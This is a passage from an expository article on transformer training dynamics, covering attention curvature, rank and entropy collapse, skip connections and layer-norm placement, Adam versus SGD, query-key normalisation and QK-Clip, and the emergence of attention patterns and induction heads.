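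To test the idea, they trained one attention head to predict the next symbol in a chain with eight possible symbols, where each symbol had a 30 per cent chance of repeating. One run used ordinary gradient descent. The other updated the values first and then took a small step on the remaining weights. Guessing would give a loss of 2.08, and the best possible loss was about 1.88. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 1.896 in the value-first run and 1.918 in the ordinary run. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 26.90 and 26.75 per cent.

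This supports the claim that updating values first speeds up learning, though the gain is modest. It does not isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because the loop operates in both runs. The derivation of the loop is exact for small steps, but it covers only a single head without Adam, normalisation or skip connections.

### What is unusual about the curvature

*What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2025) derives the full Hessian of a single attention layer with a squared-error loss and sorts its entries into blocks by the matrices they involve.

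The token vectors enter attention three times, as queries, keys and values. As a result, the main part of the Hessian grows as the square of the token vectors' size for the value matrix, but as the sixth power for the query and key matrices. In a fully connected linear network, this part grows as the square at any depth. In linear attention layers, which leave out the softmax, each added layer triples the number of times the data appears, because it uses the previous layer's output three times.

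Ormaniec and colleagues checked the growth rates in a one-block GPT-2 model that learned to add numbers, this time with the usual classification loss. The value block grew as the square of the token vectors' size, as predicted. The query block grew as the fifth power, matching the other part of the Hessian, which depends on the remaining error. Doubling the vectors' size would therefore multiply the value curvature by 4 and the query curvature by 32. At the start of training on a next-token task, typical entries in the query block were about 100 times smaller than those in the value block.

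A single learning rate works poorly for such a layer, because a step that is safe for the values may be far too small for the queries. Ormaniec and colleagues suggest that this unevenness may help explain why transformers usually need Adam or a similar method, but they did not test this hypothesis by training models.

Two features of attention contribute in different ways:

- Removing the softmax made the query and value blocks much more alike in size. It also removed all negative curvature within each block. An earlier study of image models had found that attention gives the Hessian more negative eigenvalues than convolution does, though smaller ones, and the softmax could be the reason.
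- A single matrix could replace the product of the query and key matrices and, if it is large enough, compute the same scores. The landscape would be different, however. With two matrices, the Hessian gains an extra term that comes only from multiplying them. In the example with single numbers, this term is what creates the saddle at zero.

The query and key blocks also depend on the spread of the attended tokens. If attention puts all its weight on one token, that spread is zero, and both the gradient and the curvature for the queries and keys vanish. If that token is the wrong one, neither can be used to correct the queries and keys.

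The analysis covers one layer with fixed token vectors. In a real transformer, the layers below change those vectors throughout training.

### A signal that points to the wrong token

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, except on masked tokens, so every token whose value differs from the average gets some signal. The signal is not always useful, because it depends on the tokens' current values, not on what they could contribute after more training.

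Suppose the first of three tokens holds the information that determines the answer, but the untrained value matrix maps it to 0. By chance, the second token has the value 1 and the third has 0. With equal attention weights and a target of 3, the score gradients are 0.30, −0.59 and 0.30. On this single example, gradient descent therefore raises the score of the irrelevant second token and lowers the scores of the relevant first token and the irrelevant third token by the same amount.

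Training on many examples can correct this. A token that matters by chance in one sentence is unlikely to matter in the next, while the value matrix gets a consistent push to extract something useful from the relevant token. The examples need to be varied, as the failed copying runs of Snell and colleagues showed.

Attention can also sharpen when the data contain no general pattern to learn. In a second simulation, Agarwal and colleagues trained a single head on five random inputs with random labels. Within about 100 steps the loss had fallen and one token was giving 68 per cent of its attention to a single position, although two of the five tokens still spread theirs fairly evenly. The same gradients that train a head to attend to a relevant word in real text had fitted this one to five arbitrary labels.

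## Starting conditions and aids that attention needs

The gradient that trains the queries and keys vanishes when all the tokens are the same, and nearly vanishes when attention puts all its weight on one token. A new transformer can start close to either state. In rank collapse, attention has given all the tokens nearly the same representation. In entropy collapse, it concentrates on a few tokens whatever the input. Which collapse is more likely depends on the size of the random starting weights and on the components around the attention layers.

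### How averaging makes tokens alike

Every attention layer replaces tokens with weighted averages of tokens, which tends to make them more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved how fast this happens in a network built only from attention layers, in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021). Write each token as a common vector $x$ plus its own small difference $r_i$. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ then has four parts:

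$$(x + r_i)^\top W (x + r_j) = x^\top W x + r_i^\top W x + x^\top W r_j + r_i^\top W r_j,$$

where $W$ combines the query and key matrices.

1. The first two parts are the same for every $j$, and the softmax ignores anything added equally to all of a query's scores.
2. The third part is the same for every query, so it gives all queries the same preferences.
3. Only the last part makes one query's attention weights differ from another's, and it is a product of two differences.
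4. The layer then uses these weights to average the differences themselves, so the outputs differ only by a product of three.

Each layer therefore roughly cubes the differences. Ignoring constants, differences that start at 0.1 shrink to 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. The theorem guarantees this only for small enough weights and differences, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse in experiments well outside those limits.

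In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) worked out how collapse affects training. Complete collapse leaves the query and key matrices with no gradient, and partial collapse also does harm. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine similarity between tokens, which is 0 for unrelated tokens and 1 for tokens that point the same way. For 100 tokens with 512 entries each, their formulas make a layer's output about equally sensitive to the value and query matrices at $\rho = 0$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the output is 87 times more sensitive to the value matrix than to the query matrix. The layer can then still learn what information to pass on, but it learns very slowly which tokens to attend to.

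### What skip connections repair

With a skip connection, an attention layer turns $x$ into $x + \text{attention}(x)$. Dong and colleagues multiplied out a stack of such layers into paths that go either through or around each layer. A 12-layer stack with one head per layer has 4,096 paths, and one of them goes around every layer and delivers the original tokens unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many weight settings preserve the differences between tokens, but not that typical random weights do.

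Noci and colleagues found that, with random weights, skip connections slow the collapse but don't stop it. They assumed uniform attention and linear feed-forward layers (the fully connected layers that alternate with attention). Each attention layer then adds the same vector to every token, so the part the tokens share grows while their differences stay the same. If $\alpha$ multiplies the attention output, the ratio of the squared shared part to the squared differences grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$ per attention layer.

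With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio doubles at every layer, and a hundred unrelated tokens reach an average similarity of 0.98 after 12 layers. If $\alpha$ is $1/\sqrt{L}$ in a network with $L$ layers, the ratio grows by less than a factor of $e$ in total, however deep the network is, and the similarity after 12 layers is 0.02. The same $1/\sqrt{L}$ factor kept the sharpness independent of depth in the chain of single-weight layers.

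### Scores as random energies

Larger query and key weights also keep tokens distinct by making attention less uniform, but they risk entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated the weight size at which the main danger changes from tokens becoming too similar to entropy collapse.

At the start of training the query and key matrices are random, so the scores are too. For long token vectors they follow a bell curve. Physicists had already studied the softmax of such random numbers in the random energy model, in which each of about $e^N$ states of a system has a random energy and the states with the most favourable energies are exponentially more probable. In that model the energies vary by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. A query that attends to $T$ tokens has $T$ states, so $N$ corresponds to $\log T$, and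 the natural standard deviation for the scores is

$$\sigma_a = \beta \sqrt{\log T}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply attention discriminates. A short count shows why it has a critical value:

1. Among $T$ tokens with unrelated scores, about $T^{\,1 - x^2/2\beta^2}$ have a score near $x \log T$.
2. Each of them adds $e^{x \log T} = T^x$ to the sum in the softmax, so together they add $T^{\,1 + x - x^2/2\beta^2}$. This is largest at $x = \beta^2$.
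3. The highest score among $T$ tokens is about $\sqrt{2}\,\beta \log T$, so no token has an $x$ above $\sqrt{2}\,\beta$.
4. If $\beta$ is less than $\sqrt{2}$, the largest contribution comes from a big crowd of tokens with good but not exceptional scores. If $\beta$ is greater than $\sqrt{2}$, that crowd would need scores higher than any token has, and the few top-scoring tokens take most of the weight.

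Giorlandino and Goldt used a more powerful method from statistical physics, because scores that share a query or a key are correlated when the tokens resemble one another. For tokens normalised to the same length, they found

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

This is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, for unrelated tokens, and 2 when the average similarity is 0.5. In a sequence of 1,024 unrelated tokens, the scores have a standard deviation of 3.7 at the critical point.

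Below $\beta_c$, attention on a very long sequence gives every query nearly the same average, so without skip connections a single layer makes the tokens nearly identical. Above $\beta_c$, the sum of a query's squared attention weights approaches $1 - \beta_c/\beta$ as the sequence gets longer. At $\beta = 1.8$ that is 0.21, about what equal attention to five tokens would give. The tokens stay distinct, but the random weights determine which few tokens each query attends to. Skip connections can't fix this, because they only restore lost differences between tokens.

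### The trainability diagram

Giorlandino and Goldt used these results to build an algorithm that tracks the average similarity of the tokens through a whole transformer, including skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers. It predicts which starting values of $\beta$ and $\alpha_{SA}$, a multiplier on the skip connection around attention, allow training. Above $\beta_c$, the network suffers entropy collapse. Below $\beta_c$, it is trainable if $\alpha_{SA}$ exceeds a threshold that depends on depth, and suffers rank collapse otherwise.

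The threshold arises because, when $\beta$ is below critical, each attention layer multiplies $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by $1 + \sigma_v^2/\alpha_{SA}^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the scale of the value matrix (0.2 in their experiments). With $\alpha_{SA} = 1$ the factor is 1.2, which compounds to about 56,000 over 60 layers. With $\alpha_{SA} = 2$ it is 1.05, which compounds to about 19. The feed-forward layers also add some similarity. Noci and colleagues scaled the attention output down and Giorlandino and Goldt scaled the skip connection up, but only the ratio of the two matters here.

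They tested the diagram on BERT-style models, which learn to fill in hidden words. They trained each model for one pass through TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.

| Layers | $\beta$ | $\alpha_{SA}$ | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | trainable | trained |
| 60 | about 0.02 | 1 | rank collapse | failed |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | entropy collapse | failed |

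The entropy-collapse runs used 12 layers to rule out rank collapse as the cause. The value of 0.02 is the default for a model of this shape in a widely used software library. It gives scores a standard deviation of about 0.05 for 1,024 tokens, so ordinary transformers start with almost perfectly uniform attention.

Entropy collapse at the start does not always prevent learning, though. Large values of $\beta$ prevented a one-layer model from learning at a learning rate of 0.0005, but lowering the rate to 0.0001 partly fixed this. The 12-layer models failed within one pass through the data even at the lower rate, and it is unclear whether longer training would have helped.

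The theory also fits encoders such as BERT better than language models, where each token attends only to earlier ones. The first tokens in a text have few others to average over, so their similarity changes in a more complicated way. Giorlandino and Goldt found that their predictions were accurate for the last 50 tokens of sequences about 200 tokens long. In language models, rank collapse affects the later tokens.

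### Why gradients exist at all

The same calculation, applied to the backward pass, leads to the paradox that attention seems impossible to train whether $\beta$ is below or above its critical value $\beta_c$. Noci and colleagues had shown that the gradients for queries and keys vanish if all the tokens are alike. Giorlandino and Goldt proved that for very long sequences they also vanish when the tokens are distinct, provided that $\beta$ is below $\beta_c$, because attention is then spread so thinly that no single score affects the output much. Above $\beta_c$, attention is stuck on random tokens.

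The first half of this is less sharp for finite sequences. Giorlandino and Goldt give an argument, which they describe as non-rigorous, that the calculation for infinite sequences is reliable only up to half the critical value, or about 0.71 for unrelated tokens. Between 0.71 and 1.41, rare high scores begin to matter and the behaviour changes gradually. Their measurements agreed, with the gradients going to zero only below about 0.71.

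The successful 60-layer runs started at 0.02, far below the band where the gradients have not vanished and attention has not frozen, so starting inside that band cannot be why they succeeded.

Giorlandino and Goldt argue that attention can still train because the proof of vanishing gradients holds only at the first step. The proof assumes that every pair of tokens is equally similar, an arrangement they call a simplex, and random starting vectors satisfy this almost exactly. But whatever the value of $\beta$, the skip connections carry a non-zero gradient in the first backward pass to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The first update then makes some pairs of tokens more similar than others, so the proof no longer applies. Skip connections therefore also give the error signal a way into the network that doesn't pass through the attention scores.

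This removes the contradiction, but it does not establish how soon the queries and keys get a useful gradient or how large that gradient is. The models did train, which is evidence that the gradient is sufficient. Training used AdamW, which may have helped by compensating for small gradients. A run with plain gradient descent from the same start would show how much AdamW helped.

The theory also suggests changing attention itself so that each layer subtracts the average over tokens from its output. The layer then stops adding to the common part, and the similarity no longer builds up. In a preliminary test with 30 layers, this version trained on TinyStories, while ordinary attention failed to train.

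### Where the normalisation goes

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The original transformer applied it after each skip connection, computing $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$, an arrangement called Post-LN. Most later models use Pre-LN, which computes $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that Post-LN gives large expected gradients near the output at the start of training, so a normal learning rate makes training unstable. On a German-to-English translation task, a Post-LN model trained with Adam scored 8.45 on BLEU without a learning-rate warmup and about 34 with one. When the warmup was 500 steps instead of 4,000, the score was 31.16 at one peak learning rate and 2.77 at double that rate. With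 plain SGD and no warmup, the score barely rose above zero, so the problem is not specific to Adam. Pre-LN models had stable gradients and reached comparable scores without any warmup.

Pre-LN also delays rank collapse, according to Noci and colleagues and to Giorlandino and Goldt. The vector on the skip path grows as layers add to it, while each layer's input is normalised to a fixed size. Later layers therefore change the vector proportionally less. Post-LN shrinks the vector back to its standard size after every addition, so the last layer mixes tokens as strongly as the first.

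Normalisation cannot replace the skip connection. Dong and colleagues argued that normalisation does not help prevent rank collapse, because rescaling proportional vectors leaves them proportional. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) proves that attention with normalisation but without skip connections still collapses under suitable conditions, though at an exponential rather than a doubly exponential rate.

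### Why transformers favour Adam

Plain SGD does much worse than Adam on language models, and researchers have offered three main explanations.

The first explanation for Adam's lead, given in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019), is that gradients are heavy-tailed, meaning that an occasional batch gives a gradient many times larger than usual. An SGD step is proportional to the gradient, so one such batch can move the weights a long way, whereas Adam's division limits the size of the step. This noise doesn't seem to be the whole reason, because *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) reports follow-up work in which Adam kept its lead even when every step used the full dataset, which removes this noise. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) states that the reason adaptive methods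 perform well under heavy-tailed noise is still largely unclear.

The second explanation is the mismatch between the query, key and value gradients. Noci and colleagues tested it by trying to make SGD work. They removed layer normalisation and scaled each layer's output by $1/\sqrt{L}$. Then they also multiplied the scores inside the softmax by a constant, which enlarges the query and key gradients. The table gives German-to-English BLEU scores, averaged over five runs, for models with six encoder and six decoder layers.

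| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| SGD, Post-LN | 31.36 |
| SGD, scaled layers | 32.79 |
| SGD, scaled layers and larger scores | 35.69 |
| Adam, Post-LN | 35.39 |
| Adam, Pre-LN | 35.10 |

With both changes, SGD matched Adam, and most of the gain came from the larger scores. Noci and colleagues called the evidence preliminary, and the dataset is small by current standards.

The third explanation, from Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, is based on word frequencies and does not involve attention. The $k$-th most common word in a text appears with a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the 100 most common would make up 53 per cent of the text, so rare words account for nearly half the loss.

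One simplified model treats each word as a separate problem of equal difficulty, weighted by the word's frequency. The most common word limits the learning rate. At the highest rate it allows, gradient descent multiplies the error on the $k$-th most common word by $1 - 1/k$ at each step. The most common word is learned in one step, while the error on the 10,000th takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Adam and similar methods divide by the size of the gradient, which cancels the frequency, so all words improve at the same pace.

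Kunstner and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a small GPT-2 model. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency. They then reproduced the gap between SGD and Adam without attention. To a set of handwritten digits with ten large classes, they added about 10,000 classes of five examples each, made by stamping barcodes on copies of the images. Full-batch gradient descent on a convolutional network made almost no progress on the rare classes. A linear model with imbalanced classes gave the same result. A vision transformer did similarly well with SGD and Adam when trained on ImageNet, whose classes are about equally common.

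That last result suggests that attention alone does not create a large need for Adam. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only cause, and the translation experiment is a reason for caution because translated text has rare words too, yet SGD caught up there once the query and key gradients were larger. BLEU scores may not reflect poor progress on rare words, so both results can be right, but neither explanation accounts for everything.

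### Scores that grow during training

Attention scores can grow too large during training even after a good start. Google researchers training a vision transformer with 22 billion weights found that its scores grew until the attention weights concentrated on single tokens and training failed. They fixed this by applying layer normalisation to the queries and keys before computing the scores. If each normalised query and key has 64 entries with mean 0 and variance 1, no score can exceed 8 in absolute value unless the network learns a rescaling factor.

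In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the failure in small models by using high learning rates. The learning rate at which training broke down fell as the models grew. With query-key normalisation, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained at a learning rate of 0.3, about a thousand times the peak rate of OLMo 7B. Models using µP, the scaling rule that makes learning rates transfer between widths, still needed query-key normalisation at high learning rates.

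The attention scores grew because the query and key vectors became longer, not because they became more closely aligned. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the lengths of both quadruples it. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that this quadratic dependence causes the instability. The largest score rises regularly with model size, so they extrapolated from small models and predicted that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. A test run confirmed the prediction.

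The problem returned with Muon, the optimiser that has partly replaced AdamW. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describes a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for any one token. To make Muon stable at that size, the team added a procedure named QK-Clip. According to Kimi's announcement, it works as follows:

1. After each training step, find the largest score $s_{\max}$ in the attention head.
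2. Compute $\eta = \min(t/s_{\max},\, 1)$, where $t$ is a fixed threshold.
3. Multiply the query matrix by $\eta^{\alpha}$ and the key matrix by $\eta^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ divides the reduction between them. The scores then shrink by exactly $\eta$.

If the largest score is 400 and the threshold is 100, $\eta$ is ¼, and with $\alpha = ½$ both matrices are halved. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese-language commentary on the technical report, gives figures from two runs. In a medium-sized run without clipping, scores quickly passed 1,000. In the full run the threshold was 100, and 12.7 per cent of the heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, all heads stayed below the threshold without further clipping. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss.

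A clipping threshold of 100 is very loose. If one token's score is only 10 higher than another's, its weight is about 22,000 times as large, so a head can put almost all its weight on one token without being clipped. Clipping stops runaway growth but does not keep attention spread out. A trained head that concentrates on one token because of what the text contains is working as intended, whereas in entropy collapse the choice does not depend on the text.

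Other teams have since used both remedies with Muon. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large language model, describes using QK-Clip with scores the attention code already computes, so the check adds almost no computation. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) normalised queries and keys in a model with 160 million weights and found no runaway growth, though at that size scores might have stayed moderate without normalisation.

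### A property of attention or of the recipe?

A stack of attention layers without aids does not train reliably, and neither does the original transformer without a warmup. But most of the aids have substitutes. *GradInit* (2021) trained a Post-LN transformer without warmup by adjusting the sizes of the starting weights, leaving the architecture unchanged. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) proves that passing a hidden state from one attention layer to the next can limit rank collapse without skip connections. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Kimi K3 replaces standard skip connections with a component named Attention Residuals, which carries information between layers.

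Pre-LN models are easier to train, but *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) notes that Post-LN models, when their training converges, usually outperform them. Engineers who choose Pre-LN may be giving up some quality for reliability.

Some of these weaknesses occur in other models too. *Lambda-Skip Connections* proves that state-space models, which process a sequence by updating a running memory instead of comparing tokens, also suffer rank collapse without skip connections. Rare words slow gradient descent in a linear model. Attention differs in applying a softmax to scores that are products of queries and keys. The error signal therefore fades when the scores are too similar, and the scores can grow quadratically with the weights.

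These weaknesses persist in larger models. Wortsman and colleagues measured how much a model's final loss increases when the learning rate is not optimal. Query-key normalisation reduced this sensitivity at every size, but with or without it, sensitivity increased as the models grew, and adding layers increased it faster than adding width.

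## How attention patterns form during training

Good starting weights, skip connections and normalisation let an error signal reach the queries and keys. But they do not explain how training starts, because learning where to attend and learning to use what attention collects each seem to need the other first. Studies that record which weights change first suggest that the output-side weights learn a little from a roughly even average of the input, and that this is enough to start changing the attention scores.

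### Word associations under uniform attention

Snell and colleagues had a recurrent translation model that sometimes failed to learn copying, and they wanted to know what such a model learns before its attention works. For each input position, they computed the probability the model would give the correct output word if it attended only to that position. If the model gives "dog" a high probability when it attends only to the German word *Hund*, it has learned that translation, even if its attention currently goes elsewhere.

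They then trained a model with its attention weights frozen at uniform, and compared these probabilities with the attention weights of a normally trained model. In German-to-English translation, the position that the normal model attended to most was in the frozen model's top 5 per cent by probability for 36 per cent of output words, compared with 7 per cent by chance. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the figure was 53 per cent, compared with 5 per cent by chance. So the associations learned under uniform attention partly predict which words attention later selects, although in translation the most-attended position was outside the top 5 per cent for most output words.

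Under uniform attention, the model predicts every output word from the same average of all the input words, so the early gradient strengthens the association between an input word and an output word according to how often they occur in the same pair of sentences. A classical IBM translation method from 1993 starts from the same counts. In the copying task with 40 words drawn from 60, a word in the input always appears in the output, while any other given word appears only 66 per cent of the time. If every sentence contains the same 40 words, both figures are 100 per cent and the counts are no help in matching words.

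Some starting weights let a single head learn even the uninformative version. Snell and colleagues combined eight heads and found that the model was likely to fail if all eight started from weights that had failed on their own, but one good start was enough. If half of all single starts failed, eight random ones would all fail once in 256 tries. One head can represent the solution, so the extra heads only help the model find it, as extra neurons did in the teacher-student networks.

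Word associations are not always enough. The same kind of model always learned within 300 steps to copy 40 words drawn from a set of 60, but always failed when it had to output the words in one fixed, shuffled order. The two tasks have identical co-occurrence counts. Snell and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the recurrent network's built-in tendency to read its input from left to right.

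### Changing the order of training

Han and Ghoshdastidar trained a network to detect an unknown symbol, and it showed the same order of events. A string that contains the target is always positive, while other symbols occur in both positive and negative strings, so the output layer can learn which symbol matters even when attention is uniform. When they trained both layers together on an alphabet of 50 symbols, the target's output weight rose above those of the other symbols before its attention weight did. The gap between the target's attention weight and the largest of the others reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127, out of an ideal 1.

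They then forced other orders on this task and five others. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on new examples for four of the six tasks.

| Training order | One symbol present | Two symbols both present | First and last symbols equal | Next symbol from pairs seen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Attention only | 50 | 94 | 51 | 2 |
| Output only | 86 | 75 | 50 | 16 |
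| Attention step, then output | 76 | 91 | 50 | 26 |
| Output step, attention step, then output | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 |

Taking one output step before the attention step matched joint training on five of the six tasks. The exception was the task with two required symbols, where training only the attention did about as well. That model had four heads with random output weights. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some of these weights happened to favour a target symbol from the start, which gave the attention scores a useful signal before any output step. If so, the order of training matters less in large models with many heads than in small ones.

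The output layer can also lead only briefly, as on the task of comparing the first and last symbols, where attention soon grew as fast as the output weights.

### Why the wait ends suddenly

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem to two quantities that change during training. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries each, and the correct answer is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has one score for each position and one output matrix. Let $w$ measure how far the output matrix has lined up with the correct one, with $w = \sqrt{d}$ at the end of training. Let $\Delta a$ be how much the last token's score exceeds the others, and let $\alpha$ be the last token's attention weight. Both $w$ and $\Delta a$ start at zero, so $\alpha$ starts at $1/T$.

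While $\alpha$ is small, and leaving out the minor noise from irrelevant tokens, gradient descent with very small steps follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{\alpha\, w}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The score does not move at first because $w$ is zero. The output matrix does move, but slowly, because $\alpha$ is tiny. Dividing one equation by the other gives $\Delta a \approx w^2/2$, so the score's lead grows as the square of what the output matrix has learned. The softmax exponentiates this lead, so $\alpha$ grows roughly as $e^{w^2/2}/T$.

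Solving the equations gives a waiting time of about $1.25\,T\sqrt{d}$. With 512 tokens of 64 entries, the wait looks like this:

| Share of the wait that has passed | $w$ (final value 8) | Attention weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 0.2 per cent |
| 68 per cent | 1 | 0.3 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 2 | 1.4 per cent |
| 99.7 per cent | 3 | 15 per cent |

Learning is continuous, but almost all the visible change comes in the last few per cent of the time. In Zucchet and colleagues' simulations, the wait was about $1.5\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, close to this estimate, so doubling the sequence length $T$ roughly doubles the wait.

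Unlike in real attention, this model's scores do not depend on what the tokens contain. A standard two-layer transformer also showed a plateau and a sudden drop when trained with Adam on a version of the task with randomly placed relevant tokens, although the exponents changed to 0.80 for length and 1.29 for dimension. The plateau lasted much longer with plain SGD.

### Hidden progress during a plateau

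Attention weights can change a lot while the loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head to add neighbouring numbers. The input is 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbours, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For an input that starts 5, 14, 9, the output starts 5, 2, 6. Every training step used new random sequences, so the network could not reach a low loss by memorising examples.

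The network quickly learned to copy the first number, and then the loss stalled. Within about 50 steps, about 80 per cent of its outputs were the same as the next output. The hidden vectors at different output positions had become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Unlike rank collapse in a deep network at random initialization, this similarity was low before training and rose only after a few steps.

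Gopalani and Hu also tracked the share of attention on the positions that each output needs. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but this share grew noticeably, and both the repetition and the similarity began to fall.

To test whether attention was holding the network back, they intervened during training.

| Intervention | Plateau | Peak similarity |
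|---|---|---|
| None | long | about 0.95 |
| Multiply the correct attention values by 10 from the start | shorter | about 0.6 |
| Install the final embeddings, queries and keys | none | about 0.45 |
| Install the final values and attention output matrix as well | none | about 0.15 |
| Install the final feed-forward layer | long | still high |

Multiplying the correct attention values by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. So there is strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck for this task.

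The last row seems to contradict the studies in which the output side has to learn first, but the installed feed-forward layer probably could not use the attention layer's output. A finished feed-forward layer is fitted to input in the form that the finished embeddings and values produce, and Gopalani and Hu had reset those to random weights. In the symbol-detecting network, each output weight corresponds directly to one symbol, so the output weights do not depend on a learned encoding.

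The addition task also has an unusually weak first signal, because the network must attend to both numbers before either helps much. Knowing just one rules out only one of the 17 possible answers, which lowers the best achievable loss from 2.83 to 2.77.

Softmax saturation cannot be the whole cause of such plateaus, because the plateau remained when Gopalani and Hu removed the softmax from their main model. The plateau lasted longer with the softmax. Linear attention still multiplies queries, keys and values together, so learning in each still depends on learning in the others.

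Early checkpoints of language models show the same signs, measured on eight tokens that each model generated in answer to 100 simple science questions. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between hidden vectors rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 at the start to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo 2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Some of this similarity comes from the test itself, since a model that answers with a string of line breaks processes nearly the same input at each position. Still, the results show that an early repetitive phase also occurs in full-size models, and that in OLMo 2 it was largely over within the first 600 of about 930,000 steps.

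### Partial solutions where the gradient vanishes

Copying the first number is a partial solution, and in some tasks a proof explains why training stays at one for a while. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) gave a two-layer attention network sequences in which each symbol depends on the two before it. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn probabilities, so the network had to estimate them by finding earlier occurrences of the same two symbols and counting what came next.

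Suppose the next symbol is A with probability 90 per cent after AA and 50 per cent after BA, and the two contexts are equally common. A network that uses only the last symbol does best by giving A a probability of 70 per cent, which is 20 points too low after AA and 20 points too high after BA. Training pushes a weight that responds only to the last symbol equally in opposite directions in the two cases, so the pushes cancel. It doesn't push the weights that could bring in the earlier symbol either, because the rest of the network does not use what they provide.

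Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes at such points, where the network uses fewer of the preceding symbols than the data require, as sequence length and weights go to infinity. The plateaus were still clear in their experiment with sequences of only 32 symbols. Both heads of the first layer began by attending uniformly, then both attended to the previous symbol, and finally one moved to the symbol two places back. The theorem does not cover how long the network stays at each point. Varre and colleagues attribute its escape from these points to curvature or to noise in the gradient.

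A partial solution can also be a true minimum of the training loss. Cui, Behrens and colleagues, in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied a single attention layer learning from a teacher that mixes tokens partly by position and partly by content. The loss has two minima, one in which the layer attends by position and one in which it attends by meaning. The positional minimum has the lower loss until the number of training sentences is large enough relative to the size of the token vectors, after which the semantic minimum does.

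This switch happens as the amount of data grows, unlike the sudden drops described above, which happen during a single training run. Cui and colleagues calculated where the minima lie and how low they are, under a convergence assumption that they did not prove. They did not show which minimum gradient descent reaches, so a run might settle on attending by position and stay there even with enough data for attending by meaning to be better.

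### The parts of an induction head

The best-studied sudden change in transformers is the formation of induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head predicts C. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two layers cooperate to do this:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position that holds C now also records that B came just before it.
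2. In the later layer, the induction head at the final B looks for a position that records a preceding B. It finds C and copies it to the output.

Neither head seems useful without the other, so their formation is a good test of how training gets started. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, 2024) trained a two-layer attention network on sequences with two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. A third picture then showed one of the two characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to use the context.

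There were five possible labels, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The network soon reached 50 per cent by choosing between the two labels in its input, then stalled. Its accuracy later rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues studied a network with a single working attention head in its second layer. To find out which parts were delaying each other's learning, they supplied some of the network's internal computations in ideal form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest.

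| Supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Where the previous-token head looks | much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching of characters | smooth, with no plateau |

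They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the first layer's work, the matching of queries to keys in the second layer, and the copying of the label. Earlier researchers had often assumed that copying was easy.

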